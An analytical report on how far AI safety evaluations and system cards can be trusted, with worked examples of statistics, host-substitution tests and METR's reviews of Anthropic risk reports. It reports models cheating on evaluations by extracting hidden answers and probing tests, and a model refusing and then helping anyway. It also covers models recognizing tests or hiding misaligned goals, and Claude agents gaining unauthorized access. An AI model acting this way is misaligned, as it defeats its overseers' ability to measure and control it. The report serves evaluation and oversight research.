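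| 13 of 16 people in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it | The results of similar people who tried without it |
| The model shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" | Redacted examples, and how often an expert would catch the failures |

The feasibility scores are the most reassuring of these results. The estimate of working days saved is the least reassuring, because it nearly doubled from one model to the next while the classification stayed the same. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, outsiders cannot tell whether the next model would reach it with a score of 4 out of 10 or only with an 8.

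The third row also relies on a small sample. If 13 of 16 people give a particular answer, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the wider group who would give it runs from about 54% to 96%. The answers are people's guesses about how they would have done without the model, which a control group would measure directly.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous card, also agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but objects to the evidence for it. The reviewers point out that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. One unusual opinion could matter a great deal in so small a group, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* mentions that some biology reviewers disagreed with the assumption that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5.

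The same reviewers suspect weak elicitation in a task on designing RNA sequences. People had two to three hours for it. Mythos 5.1 had a graphics processor, up to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimate from scientists' wages that the people received two to ten times the model's resources. That estimate is rough, and equal spending may be the wrong test, since an attacker who was making progress would buy more tokens. Scores at several larger budgets, which the reviewers request, would deal with the problem better because readers could see whether the score had levelled off.

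Anthropic gave outside organizations a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess for other risks, such as the model acting on its own. It disclosed no such outside assessment for biology and chemistry, where testing depends heavily on expert opinion.

### Which details need to stay secret

Developers have good reason to keep both the questions and the model answers private. A set of questions about enhancing a virus may outline the steps for doing it, and the model answers are more dangerous to publish. Publishing the questions can also cause contamination, where they end up in later models' training data and inflate their scores.

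Contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the test questions, is less of a threat to the claim that a model cannot help make weapons than to claims about its safeguards. A model that had memorized the answers to a weapons test would look more dangerous than it is, so a low score would still be reassuring. But a model that had trained on the exact harmful requests in a refusal test could learn to refuse those and still comply with others.

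Neither reason justifies withholding everything. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sorts details of biology tests into those for the public, those for trusted experts, and those that should stay private. An attacker gains nothing useful from knowing the number of questions, the margin of error, the grader's error rates, or how the developer recruited its experts.

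SecureBio published many of these details for GPT-5.5 without releasing its private questions. The model took the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test at least ten times and scored 52.0% ± 0.3%. That margin is so narrow that it must reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. If SecureBio had written 322 different questions of the same kind, the score could easily have moved by 3 points or more. Developers therefore need to explain what their error bars measure.

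Even an example question can be safe to publish after editing. McCaslin and colleagues wrote one that asks how to enhance a pathogen by genetic modification, and blacked out the pathogen, the property to enhance and every step of the answer. A reader can still see that the test requires a detailed protocol, that the model is allowed to assume it has a high-containment laboratory, and that the question is of middling difficulty (54th percentile).

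Elicitation and transcripts are harder cases. Reed and colleagues accept that a full account of the prompts and tools might help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. They suggest that an independent organization inspect the details and state publicly whether the developer followed good practice. Under STREAM, this statement can replace publication. Full transcripts are the only record of how the model got its score, but they can contain hazardous information, so *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends them only for the most complete level of sharing with evaluators.

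### Cheating, refusals and the headline number

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which used software tasks rather than biology ones, shows how much can depend on that record. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

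| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The way testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves eight honestly, fails six and cheats on six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's horizon under the first method and within it under the other two.

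None of the three ways to score a run in which the model cheated is clearly right. Counting the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting numbers robust, and relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

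If METR had published only "11.3 hours", readers would have had no hint of the cheating. A table of passes and failures doesn't show which passes came from cheating, and any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post, and says this did not change its conclusions. But it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on private information.

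Biology scores also depend on how refusals are counted. On World Class Bio, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on the questions it answered, ten points more than GPT-5.5 in SecureBio's April test. But it refused about 16% of the questions, and if those count as wrong, its score drops to about 53%, level with GPT-5.5. A misuse assessment should probably give more weight to the higher figure, since attackers look for ways around refusals, though the refused questions may be harder or easier than the rest.

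In SecureBio's transcripts of one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 wrote a refusal in every run, but often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. Someone who saw only the refusal rate would have thought the model gave no help.

### Making a secret test more trustworthy

A third party can write and run a private test, which keeps the developer from choosing easy questions or a lenient grader. SecureBio keeps a holdout set, questions it shares with no outside organization, and checks whether models do worse on it than on the rest. It gives developers overall scores without the solutions, so they can't train on individual questions, and it puts canary strings in its tests to help trace leaks.

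The questions still have to reach the model, which normally runs on the developer's servers. Evaluators have usually relied on contracts and promises not to log the prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical safeguard that Google began testing in August 2026. The model answers the questions inside a sealed computing environment, so Google cannot read the questions and the evaluator cannot copy the weights. The pilot uses a Gemini Flash Lite model and involves the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The public still has to trust the evaluator that the questions are good.

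A developer that runs its own test could at least prove that it fixed the questions in advance. It would put the questions, answer key, grading instructions and threshold in a file, add a long random number *r*, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole before testing:

*h* = H(*r*, questions, answers, grading instructions, threshold)

H is the function that computes the fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint, and the random number stops outsiders from checking guesses about the contents. After the test, a reviewer who receives the file can recompute *h*. If the result matches, the developer did not drop unfavorable questions or change the threshold after seeing the scores.

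If each question had its own fingerprint, the developer could also let outsiders choose a few questions at random for a reviewer to inspect, instead of picking flattering examples itself. A legitimate correction, like OpenAI's to ProtocolQA, would change the fingerprint, so the developer would have to publish a new one and explain why.

A developer could still publish fingerprints for ten versions of a test and later report only the most favorable one if nobody kept count. It could have trained the model on the questions beforehand. A fingerprint also doesn't show that the developer ran the test properly or calculated the score correctly, and those claims need other kinds of proof.

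When a test's questions are already public, a private set of similar questions can reveal whether models have memorized the public ones. In the best-known example, from mathematics, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k in 2024, a set of about 1,200 new problems that matched the style and difficulty of GSM8k, a popular public test of school arithmetic. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points, which suggested that they had partly memorized the old ones. The strongest models scored about the same on both tests.

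A replica in biology would be harder to make, because the writers need specialist knowledge and have to match the difficulty of the original closely. It would also need many questions. With 322 questions in each version, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 4 points, so a drop of 8 points would barely be statistically significant. With 33 questions in each, as in Anthropic's test for Claude Opus 4, a model could score 20 points lower on the replica by chance.

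## Llama 4 and hosted models: the claim that the tested model is the one in use

A test score describes only the version of the model that was tested. A developer who presents it as a product's score is also claiming that the product is the tested version. In April 2025, it became public that the leaderboard score Meta advertised for its new Llama 4 Maverick came from a different version than the one people could download.

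### What has to match

A provider runs a model's weights with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), filters that block some requests or answers, and software that determines how precisely the computer stores numbers. Changing any of these can alter the model's safety behavior.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a service that adds a fixed reminder of xAI's safety policy to the prompt and filters what users send. OpenAI ran the disallowed-content tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card without system-level safeguards, so customers may well see fewer harmful answers than the card suggests.

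Storing numbers at lower precision saves memory and money. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how often models refused 320 test prompts at decreasing levels of precision in the KV cache, which holds a model's intermediate results for the text so far.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
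| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |

Quantizing to eight bits made little difference, but quantizing to two bits removed many of the refusals. Responses to individual prompts can also change when the overall refusal rate barely does. At four bits, DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate fell by only about 2 percentage points, but the model complied with 13.3% of the prompts it had previously refused and began refusing others.

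The software that runs a model can also affect how often jailbreaks succeed. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), the success rate of jailbreaks against a small distilled version of R1 varied by 8.9 percentage points across six programs running identical weights. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the same attacks consistently.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of votes equal to

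1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time.

Meta's launch announcement, which the blogger Willison reproduced, cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The word "experimental" was the clue that the tested model was not the released one. LMArena had ranked "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", while the public download was "Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct".

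After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the experimental model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to voters. LMArena also changed its policies and added the public version to the leaderboard. AiNews reported that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

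Meta replied that it often experiments with different versions and that this one was optimized for chat. A Meta executive denied manipulating the scores, according to Neowin. The votes were real, but they were for a model that nobody could download. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta labelled the model correctly, but without telling readers that the result did not apply to the free download.

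The Maverick score measured popularity rather than safety, but a refusal rate measured on the experimental version would have been just as unreliable a guide to the public version.

### Choosing among private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million Chatbot Arena votes and 243 models. It found that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Before the Llama 4 release, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, or 43 counting the leaderboard for vision models, while Google tested 10.

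Publishing only the best score biases the result upward even if the variants are identical. If each variant's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 11 points, the better of two identical variants would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. They also simulated the advantage, but their paper gives it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

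LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes these figures. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal model, and expects this gain to disappear as new votes arrive. It denies giving large companies preferential access, saying that any developer can test variants if there is capacity. If a developer has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

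LMArena also objects that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. They do, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that kind of chance difference. New votes would correct it if they were for the version the developer released, but Singh and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees that they will be. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but readers don't have to trust their motives to accept their experiment with identical copies.

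The same selection could distort safety results. If a developer measured the rate of harmful answers from 27 similar checkpoints and reported only the lowest, that figure would probably understate the chosen checkpoint's true rate. Testing the released version on new prompts would remove this bias.

### System cards that describe another checkpoint

OpenAI's card for o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, included results from both a near-final checkpoint and the release version. The card's *Scope of testing* section says that later training improved how the model followed instructions and formats, and that OpenAI judged the earlier results still applicable. Zvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes an explanation that the Preparedness tests had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. For an absence claim, testing a less capable checkpoint is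 more worrying than testing a more capable one, because it can make the released model look safer than it is.

Some later evaluations also used a version other than the released model. xAI ran every evaluation in the Grok 4 Fast card on a "near-final release checkpoint". xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports results for the final deployed checkpoint unless it says otherwise, but outside testers of the refusal policy had only an early snapshot. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of its November 2025 index, records which developers ran their final safety tests on the released version.

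OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without a card, though it published one for the sibling model GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. Readers could apply the Thinking results to Pro only by assuming that the two models were similar enough. A product can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI takes its comparison scores for older models from their latest versions and warns that these scores may differ from those published at launch.

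A developer could rerun a sample of the tests on both the earlier checkpoint and the released one. Similar results would support applying the remaining test results to the released checkpoint.

### Comparing files and comparing answers

Downloaded weights are the easiest to check, because outsiders can compare checksums. If Meta had published a checksum for the ranked version of Maverick, outsiders could easily have seen that the download didn't match. But saving the same weights at lower precision also changes the checksum, so a mismatch doesn't show how much the model's behavior has changed.

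Customers of a hosted model receive only text, and even honest hosts running the same model may return different text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several hosts to always choose the most likely token. Across 100 queries, the answers never exactly matched those from the same models run on the researchers' own computers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare many answers statistically. Their main test works as follows:

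1. Choose 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and ask the model to continue each one.
2. Collect an average of ten continuations per fragment from the published weights, run on a trusted computer, and the same number from the host, with matching settings.
3. For pairs of continuations of the same fragment, count the positions where both have the same character. Average these counts within each source and between the two.
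4. Calculate the distance between the sources, then repeat the calculation with both samples taken from the published weights to see how large a distance chance produces. Reject the host if chance would rarely produce one as large as its own.

If *S* is the average number of matching positions, the distance is

*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(host, host) − 2 × *S*(reference, host)

Suppose two continuations from the same source match in 12 positions on average. If continuations from different sources also match in 12, *D* is zero. If they match in only 9, *D* is 6, and the tester checks whether chance could explain that difference.

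In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 hosted versions of four Llama models at nine companies, for less than $1 per audit. Although they accepted either full-precision or 16-bit weights as legitimate, 11 of the 31 versions (35%) failed. All four versions at Perplexity failed, while all those at Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together, which the paper discloses. One of Perplexity's versions was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

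A failed test shows that the text differs, but not why it differs or whether the host is less safe. The test also needs a trusted source for comparison. For a closed model, outsiders can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, or today's answers with last month's.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked three unofficial resellers of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models. At 11 of 24 endpoints (addresses that each offer a particular model), the answers looked more like those of a different model than those of the one advertised. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged endpoints that served the advertised model 3% of the time.

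The resellers also distorted safety results. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google's service but about 0.67 through the resellers. Under another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official service and 0.04 through one reseller. The researchers found that 187 academic papers had used such services.

### How a provider can escape detection

A provider can make a substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. The distance in Model Equality Testing is the square of a difference between averages, so diverting a share *q* of requests shrinks it to *q*² of what it would be if every request were diverted. Diverting 20% leaves 4% of the distance. When Cai and colleagues drew 20% of the answers from an 8-bit version of the model, the test did no better than chance.

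A provider could also recognize test queries, such as well-known benchmark questions or the same prompt sent ten times, and send them to the genuine model. If it recognized every test query, testers would receive only genuine answers, and no analysis of those answers could expose the substitution. Testers can make their queries harder to recognize by using unpublished prompts that resemble ordinary requests and sending each only once.

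A model's token probabilities are stronger evidence of which model is running than its text, but many hosts do not provide them. A host that recognized a test could also respond with probabilities from the genuine model.

Honest hosts create another difficulty, because they choose different default prompts and different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the answers are). *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that when the researchers adjusted Model Equality Testing to tolerate such differences, it never detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. Their own method measures how surprising each answer is to the claimed model, based on the probability the model gives to each token:

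*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the surprise

The method finds the temperature that brings the *z* scores closest to zero overall. This corrects for most differences in settings, because they affect the whole batch. It then counts the answers with *z* above 3, which are more likely to come from another model. On 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, but in one test setting it never detected an earlier release of the same model.

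*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit with a similar weakness. It flagged 78% of substitutions by a different base model and only 8% of small temperature changes, but also 61% of changes in how much reasoning the same model did.

### Safety differences between hosts

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 providers offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. It notes that hosts can differ in numerical precision and safety wrappers, but it does not measure refusals. Direct comparisons of refusal rates across commercial hosts of the same open weights are hard to find. Most published comparisons measure ability. For example, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes how gpt-oss-120b's scores on a mathematics test differed between hosts.

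Differences between hosts have already undermined one safety study. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Arun Jose reported that reasoning models sometimes write illegible chains of thought. Another researcher later found that legibility varied drastically between hosts, even at what seemed to be the same precision. *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider* quotes Jose conceding that bad hosting had contaminated the results. OpenRouter passes requests to many hosts and may switch between them unless the user names one.

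Refusals can also depend on how a request reaches a closed model. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini and ChatGPT moderated sensitive statements differently on their websites than through their APIs. *The name is not the model* reports sending the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through OpenRouter and through Google's service. A panel of 11 AI graders judged that the model complied with 57% of them through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. The model refused most of the most serious requests on both routes, and the gap came almost entirely from less serious ones, such as fraud and hacking. Over twelve days, compliance through OpenRouter fell from 57% to 19% while the version label stayed the same.

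A test of one model with 100 requests cannot show how common such gaps are. The author suspects that a hidden prompt or policy layer caused the gap, rather than different weights. If so, comparing checksums would not have revealed the problem. To support a claim that a hosted model is the one that was tested, a provider would need to disclose the system prompt, filters, settings and test date as well as the weights' checksum. Outsiders would also need evidence that the provider was running that configuration, which secure hardware might eventually supply.

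## Anthropic's risk reports: claims checked by reviewers under confidentiality

A developer that keeps its records private can still show them to a reviewer who promises confidentiality. Anthropic has done this several times with METR, the nonprofit that tested R1 and reviewed OpenAI's method for gpt-oss. METR checked claims from Anthropic's risk reports, where the company argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. A risk report covers more than a system card because the argument also depends on how Anthropic trains and monitors its models and uses them in its own work.

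METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Each time it agreed that the risk was low, but its access, its freedom to publish and its reasons for agreeing changed.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw | Control over what the public reads | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, an internal review, written answers, one employee interview | Anthropic checked METR's review before publication and changed nothing | Agreed, with three significant objections |
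| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other private material | The public report lacked five passages that METR had read | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | The report and private material | METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the private material out | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
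| October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact METR's review, and did neither | Agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models had limited abilities |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated AI research | The private report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had | Agreed about the risk, but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold |

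### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Sabotage here means harmful actions that a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. The report considers nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Its case rests on three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

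These are absence claims, and some of the evidence for them was private information about training and monitoring. Anthropic therefore gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's stress-testing team and samples from its alignment tests for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic also let METR ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen when testing an early checkpoint of Opus 4.

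METR accepted the claim about complex tasks and mostly accepted the other two. Its main objection was that a model might hide a bad goal without reasoning about it in writing. Reinforcement learning could have made this habit automatic and taught the model to recognize tests without mentioning them. METR still thought significant sabotage unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

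The review took about two months, and Anthropic revised its report during that time. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, while the published version lists 12, three of them significant. The revisions made the report better, but readers cannot see most of the objections that Anthropic had already dealt with.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which covered details such as how it filters training data and how its models differ across generations. METR confirmed that the redactions were small, that the public report marked where each one was, and that Anthropic had legitimate commercial or security reasons for them. Only two mattered to METR's conclusions. One removed an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms) Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model.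 A modest increase would make a hidden leap in ability less likely. The other removed a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR relied on this description when it agreed that the report also applied to Opus 4.1, so readers can't see the evidence for that part of its conclusions.

### The assurance checklist

Some of METR's reasoning depended on facts that no test of the model could establish. For example, a chain of thought that shows no sign of misbehavior is much less reassuring if training penalized those that did. METR therefore gave Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the developer must confirm or deny, with a brief explanation of each answer. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5. METR published its questions for Anthropic but could not publish the answers.

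| Assumption on the checklist | What it would take to test the answer |
|---|---|
| METR can see the model's raw chain of thought, not a summary | Reading the model's output would give some indication |
| METR's access is good enough to match the best performance seen inside Anthropic | METR could compare its scores with Anthropic's published ones, but not with unpublished ones |
| Nobody trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability | Training records |
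| Training did not penalize reasoning about deception or other misbehavior | Training records, including the graders' inputs |
| No checkpoint appeared to underperform on purpose, and monitoring would have caught it | Logs, checkpoints and tests of the monitor |
| Researchers know of nothing else essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities | Conversations with the researchers |

METR took most of Anthropic's answers in good faith, but asked for more detail on several topics. Anthropic sent evidence about the accuracy of its monitors and about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early checkpoints. It also explained how it had estimated effective compute, but METR could not directly verify the estimates. METR had only Anthropic's word that it had received no internal reports of noncompliance related to sabotage.

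To look for misrepresentations, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it published, and that person's account was broadly consistent with the checklist.

One interview is a weak check. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, an interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of reaching one of them, and ten interviews would have about a 65% chance. Volunteers are also not a random sample. METR had also asked Anthropic to make the answers available to its staff, which gave anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

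The follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic had answered that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer looks like an honest mistake, of the kind that both Anthropic and OpenAI later found elsewhere in their training. Asking for the evidence behind the answer made Anthropic check it, which exposed an error that interviews would have missed because every employee shared it.

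### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its evidence

METR (2026) based its March 2026 review of Opus 4.6 on its own measurements of the model and on Anthropic's public and private material. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried that Opus 4.6 might have recognized Anthropic's alignment tests. It also knew of some minor misbehavior that those tests had missed, which suggested they might have missed more.

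METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That was reasonable evidence, but a record of incidents can be incomplete. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

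*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's search missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed only in August, while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's involvement thus helped improve the record before METR had read any of the missing transcripts. The incident happened in a test, so METR's statement about public use still stands, but neither METR nor Anthropic seems to have known about it when METR wrote its review. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

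A model that only Anthropic's staff can use also has no record of public use. The August 2026 risk report covers some unreleased models, so METR could not rely on months of public experience with those.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covers a different claim about Opus 4.6, Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development in any field. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model, but METR found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

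METR also objected more broadly that Anthropic had argued mainly about full automation, when AI could speed up AI research substantially long before it replaced the researchers. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because its own later tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could.

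METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not accept that the report demonstrated this, so a headline such as "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would have been accurate but misleading. METR also handled revisions better than it had in 2025. In both March and May, it published one review of the report as first received and another that took account of Anthropic's planned changes, and it recommended that readers use the first. Readers could then see the objections that had prompted the changes.

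### Evidence missing from the public report

Anthropic made a longer argument about misalignment in its August 2026 report. It claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several less severe kinds. METR's reviewers saw only the internal version of this report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight.

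The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The same argument will probably be weaker for Anthropic's next models, which will be more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk, which limits how much their agreement with Anthropic should reassure anyone. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If the reviewers would agree 95% of the time when the risk was low and 5% of the time when it was high, their agreement would reduce that chance to about 0.6%. If they would agree 60% of the time when the risk was high, the chance would fall only to about 7%.

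Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all its conclusions. Although the review was not redacted, Anthropic's own public report lacked examples that the reviewers had read. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

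Even an expert who reasoned perfectly from the public report alone could have overestimated how well the monitoring works. The review tells readers that the missing examples should lower their estimate, but they cannot tell by how much because they do not know whether the examples were rare failures or typical ones. METR has some independent knowledge of Anthropic's internal monitoring because one of its researchers spent three weeks trying to get past part of it and found several new weaknesses (METR, 2026).

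The November 2026 reviews involved much more access and much heavier redaction. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on the private report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

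METR published a broader study of the same subject alongside this review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

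A true statement can mislead when its context is missing, as one detail that became public shows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's statement about how much AI was speeding up its research. The public report put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

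The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was. Someone deciding whether to prepare for faster progress would have needed both facts. Anthropic could have included them in one more sentence that gave competitors almost no technical help.

### What a reader can take from a review

Readers of a public review learn whether a knowledgeable outsider accepts the developer's conclusion and which parts of the argument they find weak. If the reviewer comments on redactions, readers also learn whether the missing material matters. METR's reviews contain enough criticism to be useful in all these ways.

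Readers still have to trust, without being able to check, that Anthropic's staff gave METR accurate and reasonably complete material, and that METR understood it and described its private evidence fairly. For the October 2026 review, the material was one document written by Anthropic, so METR could test the document's reasoning much better than its facts. A reviewer who can search the records independently depends less on what the developer chooses to show.

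In early 2026 METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies did not have to approve the public version of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but they could request redactions or withdraw without public notice, though these four stayed. If a company withdrew after seeing an unfavorable draft, the published reviews would look better than the full set. There is no evidence that this happened, but a rule requiring METR to announce any withdrawal would have let readers rule it out.

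### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. In October the company announced that it had started with METR. Six METR researchers received Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools, and had nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

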